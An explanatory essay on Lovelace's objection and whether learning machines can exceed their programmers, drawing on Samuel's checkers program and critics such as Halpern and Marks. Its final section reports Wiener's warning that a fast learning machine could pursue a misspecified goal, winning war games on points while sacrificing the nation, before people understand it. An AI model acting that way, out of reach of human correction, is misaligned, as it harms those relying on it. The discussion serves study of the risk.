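# Can a Computer That Only Executes Its Program Exceed Its Programmers? The Role of Data and Scale

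## What the question asks

The question of whether a computer can exceed its programmers belongs to the philosophy of computing and is about a century older than the electronic computer. Because a computer carries out the instructions in its program, some have concluded that it can produce nothing beyond what its programmers put in, and that a faster machine with more data only produces the same thing sooner and in greater quantity. Others reply that computers can learn to do things nobody wrote into their programs, some of them better than their makers can.

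Arthur Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. Yet the computer chooses every move by executing code that the programmer wrote. The question is where the better play comes from. If it was already in the code, it is odd that the programmer cannot play that well himself, and if it was not, its source still has to be identified.

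### From the Analytical Engine to the "electronic brain"

The classic statement of the argument comes from Ada Lovelace's *Notes by the Translator* (1843). Charles Babbage, an English mathematician, had designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer to be controlled by punched cards, like those that set the woven patterns on a Jacquard loom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, a large model was under construction when Babbage died in 1871, but nobody ever built the engine at full scale. Lovelace translated a French account of the design and added seven notes, lettered A to G. *An Enchantress of Number?*, a reassessment of her mathematical reputation, points out that these notes are her entire scholarly output.

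Note G contains a program. It sets out, operation by operation, how the engine could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that turns up in formulas for sums of powers. Lovelace's method gets each number from the ones before it. In her numbering the first is B1 = 1/6. For the next, her formula comes down to

0 = −3/10 + 2 × B1 + B3

which gives B3 = −1/30. The engine would then use both values to find the number after that, 1/42, and so on for as long as anyone cared to run it, repeating one group of operations more often at each stage. Whoever prepares the cards has to know the formula. They do not have to know the fractions.

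In the printed table, one division has its numerator and denominator swapped, so an engine that followed the table exactly would have produced a wrong number. Lovelace allowed for such errors in Note A, writing that even if the mechanism was unerring, "the cards may give it wrong orders".

Lovelace's famous sentence comes near the start of Note G, just after a warning against exaggerated ideas of what the Analytical Engine could do. The engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", and it could follow analysis but not anticipate new truths. This claim is narrower than it looks on its own, because at the end of the preceding note she had insisted that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided people knew the series of operations required. She thought this might be its most valuable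 ability.

The sentence resurfaced in a dispute over newspaper language. In the autumn of 1946 the British press was calling the new electronic calculating machines "electronic brains", and Douglas Hartree, a physicist and computer pioneer at Cambridge, wrote to *The Times* to object. He wrote that the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" by their human operators. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) reports that the headline over the letter, published on 7 November, called "electronic brain" a misleading term and the machine no substitute for thought. But on the same day *The Daily Telegraph* reported Hartree as saying that the implications of computers were too vast for anyone to conceive how they would affect civilisation.

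Hartree returned to the subject in his book *Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1949), in a passage that Gonçalves quotes at length in *Can machines think?*. Hartree wrote that people have to do "all the thinking" in advance, when they design the machine and when they prepare its instructions, even if those instructions call for something like judgment. He had learned only after his letter to *The Times* that Lovelace had made the point a hundred years earlier, and he quoted her. He then added a reservation that later users of the argument have tended to omit. He wrote that it might be possible to construct equipment that could "think for itself", or that could acquire something like a conditioned reflex as a basis for learning, but the machines built or planned at the time did not seem to him to have this property.

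Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, took the quotation from Hartree's book and called the argument "Lady Lovelace's Objection", the name still used today. It is the sixth of nine objections to thinking machines that he set out to answer. He included two variants, that a machine can never do anything really new and that it can never take us by surprise. Later in the paper he restated the objection as the claim that the machine can only do what we tell it to do, although Lovelace's sentence has no "only" in it. Originating nothing, doing nothing new and causing no surprise are also different things, and a machine could well do one of them and not another.

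### What a person writes and what training sets

Lovelace and Hartree had hand-written programs in mind. Turing explained that to make a machine do what a human clerk does, one asks the clerk how he does it and translates the answer into a table of instructions. A typical instruction might be to add the number in one storage position to the number in another. In such a program, data are what the instructions operate on. Lovelace carefully separated the two, explaining that the operation cards determine which operations the engine performs and have no bearing on the particular numbers. Different numbers produce different results, but they don't change how the engine treats the next number.

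With a trained model, some of the data change how the machine will treat the next number. The smallest possible example shows how.

Suppose a courier firm wants to predict how many minutes a delivery will take from its distance in kilometres. A programmer who knows the trade could write the rule down:

minutes = 3 × kilometres

The 3 is hers. She knows how fast the couriers ride, and she put it there. If she does not know, she can write this instead:

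minutes = *w* × kilometres

and add a second piece of code that adjusts *w* in the light of past deliveries. The adjustable number *w* is a parameter, also called a weight. The code that adjusts it is the training code, and the formula with its weight filled in is the model.

The training code needs a measure of better and worse, called the objective, which training is set to reduce or increase. Here the programmer chooses the squared error, the difference between the predicted and actual times multiplied by itself. She must also choose a starting value for *w*, say 1, and a step size, say 0.05. She then supplies one record, a delivery of 2 kilometres that took 8 minutes.

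With *w* at 1, the model predicts 1 × 2 = 2 minutes. It is off by 2 − 8 = −6, so the squared error is 36. The training code next works out how fast the squared error changes as *w* changes. For this formula the rate is twice the error times the distance:

2 × (−6) × 2 = −24

The minus sign means that the error falls as *w* rises. The code then multiplies this rate by the step size and subtracts the result from the old weight:

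new *w* = 1 − 0.05 × (−24) = 2.2

After this one step of training, the model predicts 4.4 minutes, and the squared error has dropped from 36 to 12.96. A second step on the same record raises *w* to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 4, where the error is zero.

The programmer wrote the shape of the formula, the objective, the starting value, the step size and the rule for taking a step, but she did not write the value 2.2. If the same delivery had taken 10 minutes, the same code would have moved *w* to 2.6. With three deliveries on record, of 2, 3 and 5 kilometres in 8, 12 and 19 minutes, the average squared error is smallest when *w* is about 3.87. That number does not appear in the code, and it is not the pace of any single delivery. Still, anyone with the code and the three records could have worked it out by hand.

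What she wrote also limits what the data can do. If every courier loses three minutes at the customer's door, the model can't learn this from any number of records, because a formula that only multiplies distance by a number has no term for a fixed delay. The objective matters even more. Samuel's program scored a board position by adding up several features, each multiplied by a weight, and learning could adjust the weights. But Samuel fixed by hand the sign of the feature that compares the number of pieces on each side. He noted that with that sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning could only make it better at giving pieces away. He in effect called the sign one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

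Large modern systems, including the transformer models behind today's chatbots, have the same parts but far more parameters. People write the training code and choose the objective. Training sets the parameters, and the behaviour they produce is the system's learned behaviour. "Program" is best kept for the code that people wrote, because an argument can go wrong if the word means that code in one line and the code plus the trained parameters in the next.

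Scale is the amount of computation, data and parameters used to build or run a system, and it affects the two kinds of machine differently. A faster Analytical Engine would have printed the same Bernoulli numbers sooner. A trained model with more data ends up with different parameters, and a model with more parameters can fit patterns that a single *w* cannot. According to Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, the abilities of transformers grow with the size of the model and of its training data, gradually in some tasks and abruptly in others. He counts addition among the abrupt ones because a sum is scored as either right or wrong. None of this settles whether scale changes anything in principle.

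### Three senses of "exceed"

A machine exceeds its makers in performance when it does a task better than they can, as Samuel's program did and a pocket calculator does. Lovelace accepted that a machine could calculate more reliably than the people who built it. She compared calculations of the moon's motion published by several astronomers. Of about 295 coefficients, only 101 agreed exactly, and fourteen differed even in whether they were positive or negative. She allowed that some of the disagreement might come from the observations, but said the engine "would entirely obviate" the errors of calculation.

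A computer exceeds its makers in knowledge when it produces correct results that they did not have, or that nobody had. The Analytical Engine would have done this as soon as it computed a Bernoulli number that nobody had computed before. Lovelace wrote that people might even invent arbitrary laws for a series, set the engine to work on them, and get results "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining". She accepted that this could happen, though she expected little practical use from it and ranked it as a "philosophical amusement".

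A machine exceeds its makers in the sense of origination when it produces something for which it deserves the credit and they do not. Lovelace wrote in Note A that the engine might compose elaborate pieces of any length and complexity if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a form it could handle. Such a piece could be new to everyone alive and better than anything Babbage could have written, and people could still argue over whether the credit belonged to the engine or to those who had worked out the rules of harmony for its cards. Lovelace evidently would have credited the people, since she denies in the same set of notes that the engine originates anything. Turing expected his critics to take the same view. He predicted that if a machine surprised him, they would say that such surprises came from some creative act of his own and "reflect no credit on the machine".

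The three claims require different evidence. A match can settle a claim about performance. A claim about knowledge requires checking that the result is correct and searching what people already knew. Neither a match nor a search can settle a claim about origination without a prior view of what earns credit.

Much of the dispute comes from switching between these senses. Someone who thinks machines are limited may start from Hartree's remark that the computer follows its instructions exactly, which is true of the checkers machine at every move, and conclude that the machine could never outplay its programmer. An enthusiast may argue in the other direction, from a won match to the conclusion that the machine thought of the winning moves by itself. Both inferences need a further premise, which people usually leave unstated.

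The question is also unclear about whom the machine is supposed to exceed. The programmer at the courier firm may never have made a delivery. A model trained on the firm's records can easily predict better than she can, yet no better than the couriers whose rides it was trained on. Exceeding the programmers is therefore different from exceeding the people whose work produced the data, and positions in the dispute divide partly over this distinction.

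The limit view is that a programmed machine cannot truly exceed its programmers, no matter how fast it is or how much data it has. The data-limit view is that a learning machine can exceed its programmers but not the human knowledge in its data. The learning view is that a machine can execute its program exactly and still exceed both its programmers and the human knowledge in its data.

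## The case that a machine cannot exceed its programmers

Written out in steps, the argument for the limit view runs as follows.

1. A computer does nothing except carry out instructions on the input it receives.
2. A learning procedure is itself a set of instructions that people wrote.
3. A faster computer carries out more steps in the same time, and more data gives it more input. Neither adds a new kind of operation.
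4. Whatever comes out when a computer carries out its instructions, its programmers put in.
5. So a computer that learns, however fast it is and however much data it has, gives back only what its programmers put in.
6. So it cannot truly exceed them.

People who disagree about the conclusion can agree on most of the first three steps. A working computer carries out its instructions. Training code is ordinary code. In the courier example, the programmer wrote the rule that moved the weight from 1 to 2.2, and the machine applied it by multiplying and subtracting. With a million deliveries on record, it would do the same arithmetic more times.

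The argument depends mainly on step 4. The first three steps describe what happens in the machine, while step 4 is a claim about where the results come from, and its truth depends on what "put in" means. If people put in only what they already know, step 4 is false even of Lovelace's 1843 program, which specified the formula but not the fractions it was meant to compute.

The phrase could instead mean that the programmers supplied everything that determines the result, as Lovelace's formula determines each fraction. Step 4 is then true of any hand-written program that runs without outside data, but step 6 no longer follows. The makers of a pocket calculator determined its answer to every multiplication, yet it multiplies better than they do. The phrase could also mean that the programmers deserve the credit for the result. Step 6 then follows, as a claim about who originated the result, but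 step 4 is now the claim in dispute.

Learning makes the middle reading harder to maintain. The courier firm's programmer only partly determined the value 2.2, which also depended on somebody else's 8-minute ride. To keep step 4, someone who holds the limit view has to either count the data as something the programmers put in or treat it as raw material that contributes nothing of its own.

### Samuel's reply to Wiener

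The best-known defence of step 4 came from Arthur Samuel, even though he had built the most famous of the learning checkers machines. He was responding to Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in May 1960, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and cited the learning checkers machines as part of his evidence. Samuel's reply appeared in the journal *Science* that September.

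Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from an occasional malfunction, according to the passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a version of this sentence that includes the words "Wiener, to the contrary".

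Samuel then argued that a machine's apparent intentions are either those of the programmer, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer also specified. The second category allows for learning. If training raises the weight a checkers program gives to holding the centre of the board, the program will seem to an opponent to want the centre. On Samuel's account, that apparent wish derives from the aim of winning, which he had set, through a learning rule that he had written.

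Samuel's program had learned to outplay him, so when he denied that the machine had a will of its own, he can hardly have meant that a program never outplays its author. His claim was about intentions, which makes it effectively a claim about what a machine can originate.

Samuel still held both positions two decades later. In 1952 Wiener had written, in a calmer paper on the future of automatic machinery, that the machine's dangers were only those of human stupidity in material form, not those of an independent will. Samuel (1981), in comments on that paper for the mathematician P. R. Masani, judged the conclusion "still valid". In the same set of drafts, he expected computers to enter many of the domains that Wiener had thought closed to them, and he listed their advantages over the brain, including a million-fold greater speed.

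At the end of his 1960 reply, Samuel wrote that anyone who thinks the machine can act without instruction must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as the machine's. He evidently expected readers to find both options absurd, but many people don't find the second one absurd, at least if "mechanical" means that human actions have entirely physical causes. A person's aims also derive from earlier things, such as genes, upbringing and teachers. If having such origins is enough to rule out originality in a machine, a pupil can't exceed her teachers either. Samuel therefore needed a difference between people and machines, but he assumed one without saying what it was.

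### Thought in a can

In *No Ghost in the Machine*, Mark Halpern, who joined IBM's programming research division in 1957, tries to explain why the illusion of a thinking machine is so strong. He describes the computer as a device for executing "preserved human thought", stored as algorithms. An algorithm is a finite procedure whose steps are each simple enough for any ordinary person to carry out, but some algorithms have billions of steps, and only a machine can get through those. An observer sees output that looks like the product of thinking and concludes that the thinking happened inside the machine. Halpern compares this to concluding that there is an orchestra inside a CD player.

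Halpern reads Lovelace's sentence about what the engine can do as claiming both that the machine can do only what people know how to order it to perform, and that it can do all of it. He dismisses Turing's point that she left out the word "only", since he thinks she plainly meant it. The "all" interests him more, because it explains why computers keep doing new and startling things. Each time people learn how to order something new, the machine can do more, and observers credit the machine instead of those people.

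This makes the limit view very hard to refute with a demonstration, since its holders can always credit a new feat to a new algorithm. Halpern argues that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was not playing chess at all when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, because chess tests human concentration, memory, stamina and the ability to recognise similar positions. Deep Blue did without these by analysing every position from scratch at great speed. That may be a fair account of how it won, but the win still answers the narrower question of whether the machine could beat the people who built it.

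Halpern accepts that a system with enough layers of processing may surprise even its designer, and that a robot may do something that would horrify its programmer. The program still caused the action, and Halpern holds that the responsibility lies with the programmer or with the commander who sent the robot out, never with the robot. In his version of the argument, step 4 covers unintended actions as well as planned ones.

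Machine learning is the hard case for Halpern's argument. He describes a program that learns to recognise cats from thousands of pictures without anyone telling it what to look for. He says that whole layers of the network gain or lose weight as a reward or punishment. Training in fact adjusts each weight separately, according to how much it contributed to the error, but his argument doesn't depend on this detail. Halpern grants that nobody knows what the trained program uses to identify cats, and suggests that it might be a single bright pixel in the corner that all the cat pictures happen to share. Researchers are already working on the question, and he predicts that once they have the answer, the breakthrough will turn out to be "just more software".

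Here he moves from the claim that there is no magic in a trained network to the claim that the programmers put its method there. If researchers work out afterwards how the network picks out cats, they will have shown only the first. Similarly, a biologist who explains how the eye focuses light has not found out who designed it.

### Faster machines and the same operations

Step 3 has its own defenders, most of them associated with *Mind Matters*, a website of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. The center's founding director, the engineering professor Robert Marks, illustrates the step with an old joke. A man buys tomatoes at two dollars a pound, drives them to market, sells them at one dollar a pound, and cannot understand why he is losing money. His accountant tells him to get a bigger truck. Marks writes in *AI Just Needs a Bigger Truck!* that people who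 expect more computing power to produce new ideas are making the accountant's mistake, because "all computers can really do is calculate".

The joke relies on the Church–Turing thesis. In the 1930s Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. The thesis is that such a machine, given enough time and tape, can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Today's computers therefore can do nothing in principle that Turing's machine could not. Marks allows that Turing's machine might need a trillion years for some of what they do, and in the Mind Matters interview *Six Limitations of Artificial Intelligence As We Know It* he says that the same limit applies to quantum computers.

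Marks's best argument for step 4, also from the interview, concerns search. He and his colleagues once simulated a playground on which "bullies" chased "dweebs", and had a program evolve the dweebs' behaviour so that the colony would survive as long as possible. They were astonished by the strategy it found, in which one dweeb at a time drew off all the bullies until they killed it, then another took its place, and the colony lasted a very long time. When the researchers went back to the code, they saw that this strategy was among the vast number they had laid out for the program to try. They had also set long survival as the goal. Marks concludes that they had been surprised by something they had provided themselves.

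He compares such a search to baking cakes with different amounts of each ingredient. With four ingredients and ten possible amounts of each, there are 10,000 possible cakes. A cook who lists the possible amounts has, in a sense, written down the best cake, and a machine that tries every combination merely picks it out. The courier model can be described the same way. When the programmer wrote "minutes = *w* × kilometres", she wrote down every rule of that form, including the one where *w* is 2.2, and the delivery record determined which one the model uses.

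This defends step 4 better than merely asserting that nothing comes out which nobody put in, because it includes an account of where the result was before the machine found it. It applies to any system that adjusts weights in a formula of fixed shape, however large. But it counts a result as put in even if nobody knew of it. The cook who wrote down the amounts does not know which cake is best, which is what she wanted to find out. In the same sense, whoever lists every possible string of letters up to a certain length has written down every book, past or future, that fits within that length. If Marks's researchers put in the self-sacrificing dweebs merely by not excluding them, then "put in" no longer implies that anyone had the idea.

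In the Mind Matters interview, Marks makes the same argument about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a master at the board game Go. He calls it an incredible accomplishment and accepts that some of its moves surprised people, but it was still playing Go, as its programmers had built it to do. He would have been impressed if it had gone on to give investment advice without further programming. He would also accept a program passing the Lovelace test, which he describes as doing something that its programmers cannot explain.

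His colleague Eric Holloway gives this test a stricter form in Mind Matters' *Computers Are Getting Faster But Are They Getting Smarter?* Holloway argues that a system is smart only if it can produce unexpected output even after someone fully understands its every component and interaction. He holds that people can always completely understand a Turing machine because its parts are so simple. Since all computers are Turing machines, he concludes that no computer will ever be smart. This conclusion follows from his definition, so no future machine could refute it. The claim of complete understanding is also hard to reconcile with a result Marks cites in the interview, that no algorithm can answer some questions about what a program will do. Someone can know every rule of a machine and still have to run it to find out what it will do.

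Holloway says that a Turing machine can model all physical phenomena, and that nothing a Turing machine can model is smart. If the human brain is physical and does all of a person's thinking, then people aren't smart either, a conclusion Holloway may not want. His argument can exempt people only if human thought includes something outside physics. Marks guesses at something similar when he says that creativity and consciousness are probably not algorithmic, openly taking one side of the choice Samuel described. A reader who doubts that the mind contains anything of the kind has no reason from these essays to think the limit applies to machines but not to people.

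*To Produce and Serve*, an anonymised conference manuscript on computing, capital and the state, reaches the limit view from a critique of the computer industry rather than from such beliefs about the mind. It defines computer science as the efficient automation of precisely defined tasks. A task qualifies if numbers can represent the situation without losing much, if the computer can observe and affect whatever matters to the task, and if a number can measure success. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, fits the definition because its task is to use a huge body of human text and human ratings of replies to return a reply that probably resembles the highly rated ones. The manuscript concludes from its definition that computers "can't do anything besides exactly what they are told to do". It calls this the theoretical basis of all electronic digital computing and argues that machine learning has not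 changed it, so ChatGPT and GPT-4, one of the models behind it, are still just computers.

*To Produce and Serve* notes that the space shuttle Challenger was only a machine behaving as its builders had built it, yet it took a long investigation to find out why it was lost. Nobody ordered the shuttle to break up, so "doing what it was told" has to include behavior its builders never intended. If a machine can do exactly what its makers told it to do, in this sense, with results none of them wanted or expected, then it could also do what they told it to do better than they can. The manuscript also quotes a speaker at a 1951 meeting on cybernetics who said it would be a horrible comment on the builders of computing machines if they could not build one that beat human beings over some narrow range.

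Several of these writers have a practical reason for holding the limit view. Halpern fears that people will blame robots for what programmers and commanders do. Samuel complained that Wiener's followers were attacking the computer for human failings. The manuscript focuses on who gives the orders and who profits when machines carry them out. These concerns are about responsibility, and a person can share all of them and still think that some machines know more, or play better, than the people who made them.

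### The limit set by the data

People who hold the data-limit view can accept that training finds things the programmers never knew. They argue that if the training data are records of what people have said and done, then people already had whatever training finds in them.

Marks also makes this argument briefly, apparently without noticing how much it differs from his other one. In the Mind Matters interview, he says computers "can only take the data which they've been presented and interpolate". To interpolate is to fill in values between known ones. The courier model has records for 2, 3 and 5 kilometres, and for 4 kilometres it predicts about 15 and a half minutes, which is probably close enough. For 40 kilometres it predicts about 155 minutes, but the records include no trip nearly that long, and the firm might well send a van for one. The model has extended the pattern in its data and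 has no way to detect that the pattern stops.

*To Produce and Serve* makes a stronger version of the point that is harder to defend, claiming that ChatGPT will not write a sentence unlike any in its training data. Taken literally, this is easy to refute, since a program that strings familiar phrases together at random will soon produce a sentence nobody has written. A defender should concede that the machine can write new sentences and make two better points instead.

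The first comes from the objective. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, gets most of its training by predicting the next word in texts that people wrote. Suppose that 100 of these texts complete the phrase "The capital of Australia is", and that 80 say Sydney and 20 say Canberra. The model has to give each answer a probability. For every text it receives a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and training reduces the average penalty. If the model gives Canberra a probability *q* and Sydney the rest, the average is

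−0.2 ln *q* − 0.8 ln(1 − *q*)

The average penalty is smallest, at about 0.50, when *q* is exactly 0.2. A model that gave Canberra, the correct answer, a probability of 0.9 would have an average penalty of about 1.86, and training would push it back towards the popular mistake. The best possible score goes to the model that gives each answer as often as people do, errors included. More parameters and more text of the same kind would bring a model's *q* closer to 0.2, but would not make it more accurate than the people it copies.

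The second point concerns choosing among new combinations. Marks says that great scientists such as Galileo and Einstein had to discard the data they were given and come up with something brand new. That is not quite accurate, since Galileo gathered more data with his telescope, but the argument can be repaired. A model trained on everything European astronomers had written before Copernicus published his sun-centred system in 1543 could recombine what it had read to produce the sentence that the earth goes round the sun. It could just as easily produce the sentence that the sun goes round Mars. Its only standard for preferring one to the other would be resemblance to what astronomers had written, and neither sentence resembles that closely. On this version of the view, a machine fitted to human records may well produce a new truth, but it cannot distinguish that truth from the many new falsehoods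 it could produce as easily.

Both points apply to systems that learn only from the human record. A machine that also gets corrections from another source, such as the rules of a game or an automatic proof checker, falls outside the argument as stated. Someone who holds the data-limit view then has to say either that those corrections are really human knowledge or that they make little difference.

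Even this strong form of the data-limit view allows a machine to exceed its programmers, which the limit view must deny. Marks argues that Watson, the IBM system that beat the world champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, understood nothing. He attributes its win to having all of Wikipedia and the internet available and a fast computer to search them. On this account, Watson won because of what was in its data, and its programmers did not need to know the answers. A machine that gathers what thousands of people know can exceed any one of them in range, including its programmers, even if every fact it contains was already known to someone.

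A defender of the limit view can reply that people put in all of those facts, even if the programmers did not. That is true, but it replaces the programmers in step 4 with everyone who ever wrote anything down. The amended argument shows at most that a machine can't exceed humanity as a whole, which leaves open whether it can exceed its programmers.

### What would count against each view

Since its more careful holders accept that machines win at checkers, chess and Go, another won match will not trouble the limit view. To give it up, they would have to be shown

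- that the programmers did not put in a system's learned behaviour, even in the broad sense in which they put in things they never foresaw;
- that working out the consequences of what people supplied can give them knowledge they did not have;
- that more computation and data can change what a machine is able to do as well as how soon it does it, although the basic operations stay the same;
- that some standard of credit which people meet, fixed before anyone looks at the machine's results, is one that a machine can meet too.

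The data-limit view is easier to test, because its holders make a claim about results. They would have to be shown

- a model trained on people's records that does the task better than the best of those people, as judged by something other than agreement with the records;
- a correct result that a search of earlier human work does not turn up, confirmed by a check that does not rely on the machine's word;
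- how many other results the machine produced, and who did the choosing. An editorial note in the Mind Matters interview says that computer-generated art typically involves many composites, from which the programmers choose the most comprehensible for publication. If the same happens with a discovery, the people who threw out the failures supplied the judgment that the machine is supposed to lack.

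## The case that a machine can exceed its programmers

People who hold the learning view need an example of a machine that executed its program exactly and still did something its programmer could not. Around 1960, their best example was Samuel's checkers program. Samuel published enough detail for readers to work out where the better play came from.

### How the program chose a move

Samuel picked checkers because the rules are simple, yet nobody knew a procedure that guaranteed a win or a draw. He estimated that following every path through the game would involve about 10^40 choices of moves, which would take 10^21 centuries at three choices every billionth of a second. His machine, an IBM 704, usually had about 30 seconds per move, so the program looked only a few moves ahead. Counting both players' moves, it looked at least three ahead in the opening, and further, up to twenty, where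 a capture was pending. It then scored each position it had reached.

Of the weighted features that made up the score, the most important was the lead in pieces, with two kings worth three ordinary pieces. Others measured such things as control of the centre or how many squares a side could move to. A cut-down version with two features is enough to show how the scoring works:

score = 8 × piece lead + *w* × centre lead

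Suppose the machine has three possible moves and the opponent has two replies to each. Each lead is the machine's count minus the opponent's.

| Machine's move | Reply | Piece lead | Centre lead | Score with *w* = 1 | Score with *w* = 4 | Score with *w* = 1 and −8 in place of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a piece | a | +1 | −2 | 6 | 0 | −10 |
| Take a piece | b | +1 | −3 | 5 | −4 | −11 |
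| Hold the centre | a | 0 | +3 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Hold the centre | b | +1 | +2 | 10 | 16 | −6 |
| Give up a piece | a | −1 | +1 | −7 | −4 | 9 |
| Give up a piece | b | −1 | 0 | −8 | −8 | 8 |

With *w* at 1, the best position in the table scores 10, but the machine can reach it only if the opponent cooperates. Samuel therefore had the program assume that the opponent would pick the reply with the lowest score. The program then chose the move whose lowest score was highest, a procedure he called minimax. The lowest scores for the three moves are 5, 3 and −8, so the machine takes the piece. Changing only *w*, to 4, makes them −4, 12 and −8, and the same instructions then lead the machine to hold the centre instead.

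The last column shows the scores with the sign of the piece lead reversed. The lowest scores are now −11, −6 and 8, so the machine gives a piece away. The look-ahead and the minimax procedure work as well as before, but they now pick moves that help the machine lose. Samuel wrote that he could have found the right sign by testing if he had not known it.

### How it learned

Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In the simpler kind, rote learning, the program saved positions from its games along with the scores it had computed for them using minimax. If the program was looking three moves ahead and reached a saved position, the saved score already accounted for three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. If it saved the new score too, it might in effect look nine moves ahead in a later game.

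With two kings against one, nearly every line of play eventually led to a win, so all moves looked equally good and the program could put off winning indefinitely. Samuel solved this by reducing a score slightly for each move it was carried back, which made a quick win worth more than a slow one and gave the program the "sense of direction" he said it needed.

The rote learner played against itself and many people, including several checkers masters, and followed games from books. By the time Samuel wrote, it had about 53,000 positions on tape. It opened very well and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and definitely not an expert. He estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to play a noticeably better middle game.

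The other kind of learning changed the weights. Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during a game, while Beta kept its weights fixed. On each turn, Alpha compared the score it had given the board at its previous move with the score it now got by looking ahead from the current position. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so features that had counted in the position's favour gained weight and those that had counted against it lost weight. If the new score was lower, the adjustment went the other way. When Alpha won a game, Beta received its weights. When Alpha lost, it got a black mark, and after three of these the program usually set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero, in case Alpha had got stuck.

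Samuel himself pointed out that it was odd for the program to improve its scoring when its only yardstick was that same scoring. The method could work because a score found by looking ahead is more reliable than one read straight off the board. A player who only counts pieces does not see a trap, but looking a few moves ahead reveals the loss of a piece, which counting can detect. Most of the correction therefore came from the rules of checkers, which determine what follows from a move. The program also needed the fixed weight Samuel gave to the piece lead. Without it, he remarked in a note, the program might have based its scores on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. The scores would then have agreed with each other perfectly but had nothing to do with good play.

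Samuel supplied the rules, the goal, the learning procedure and a list of 38 candidate features. The program used 16 of these features at a time. He withheld standard openings and other expert advice. Some features were loosely based on what strong players look for, but he had found others more or less by accident, and these had nothing to do with the usual checkers lore. He could not define some of the experts' concepts well enough to program them.

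Samuel did not supply the weights, or even their signs. In one series of tests, 13 or 14 games were enough to show that many of the starting signs were wrong, and the program changed them. After 42 games and 1,039 rounds of adjustment, the largest learned weight, 2^18, belonged to a feature that combined freedom of movement with control of the centre. Samuel could see this number in the printout, but he had not known it beforehand. He thought that apparently nobody knew enough about checkers to list features that did not overlap.

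### How well it played

In the first series of 28 games with adjustable weights, Alpha beat Beta 16 times and lost 12. The early games were extremely poor. By the third set of seven games, some fairly good amateurs who tried the machine found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end of the series it was described as "a better-than-average player". Samuel then revised the procedure, and in the first 28 games of the next series Alpha won 18, drew six and lost four.

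Samuel's evidence that the program could learn to outplay him in eight or ten hours consists of games between two versions of the program and the opinions of amateurs. A score from a long match against Samuel would be better evidence. Wiener, who accepted the claim, put the time at 10 to 20 hours. There is no particular reason to doubt the claim, since Samuel was reporting his own defeat. But he was not a checkers master, and he warned that he had not run enough games to prove that the learning was stable or that it would find the best weights. After 28 games, the program with adjustable weights still could not win with two kings against one in a corner.

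The program's reputation soon outgrew this record. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM's *Research News* called a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, no recognised master had ever won it, and his tournament results never justified his claim to be a master. IBM's later *The games that helped AI evolve* calls him only a "self-described" checkers master.

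A program that could challenge the best human players took another three decades. The University of Alberta began work on one, Chinook, in 1989. It lost a world championship match in 1992 and became champion in 1994, when the human titleholder withdrew for health reasons after six drawn games. By 1996 it was clearly stronger than any person, and in 2007 the team announced that it had solved checkers. Chinook was a different program by different people, so we can infer little about Samuel's learning method from its success, but it does show that a computer can beat strong checkers players as well as weak ones.

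The limit view concerns the programmer, so the strength of Nealey or of the world champion is irrelevant to it. Samuel's program only had to beat Samuel to exceed its maker in performance. The program also poses a difficulty for the data-limit view, because Alpha learned mainly from its games with Beta and did not use a collection of expert games to set its weights. Someone who holds that view could answer that the list of features came partly from human players, and that a program limited to these features never got beyond good amateur play.

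### Wiener's warning

In December 1959, five months after Samuel's paper came out, Wiener gave the lecture that became his article in *Science*. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which could make them both effective and dangerous. He allowed that the list of factors a checkers machine considers might be rigid. But he wrote that people who had played against such machines said the machines showed originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy.

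Wiener also knew about the weak endgame, and he attributed it to the machines' use of one strategy from start to finish. On a nearly empty board, the main problem is to manoeuvre into position, and direct attack matters less. He considered the weakness a fault in the design rather than a limit of machines in general, and he saw no reason why a machine could not learn a separate policy for the endgame.

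Wiener conceded that people may well be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they build "sooner or later", but he worried that understanding would come too late. If a machine works much faster than people do, it can finish its task before anyone has worked out how it is doing it, and by then criticism is too late to prevent harm. He compared this to a driver who reacts to what he sees only after his car has run into a wall.

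Wiener's example of a bottle factory shows that the danger requires little originality. If someone programs the factory for maximum production, unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The factory has done exactly what its instructions required. Wiener also thought that learning machines might one day control weapons and would have to train on war games, because nobody could let them practise on real wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. The checkers program with the wrong sign has the same fault, but the only harm is a lost game.

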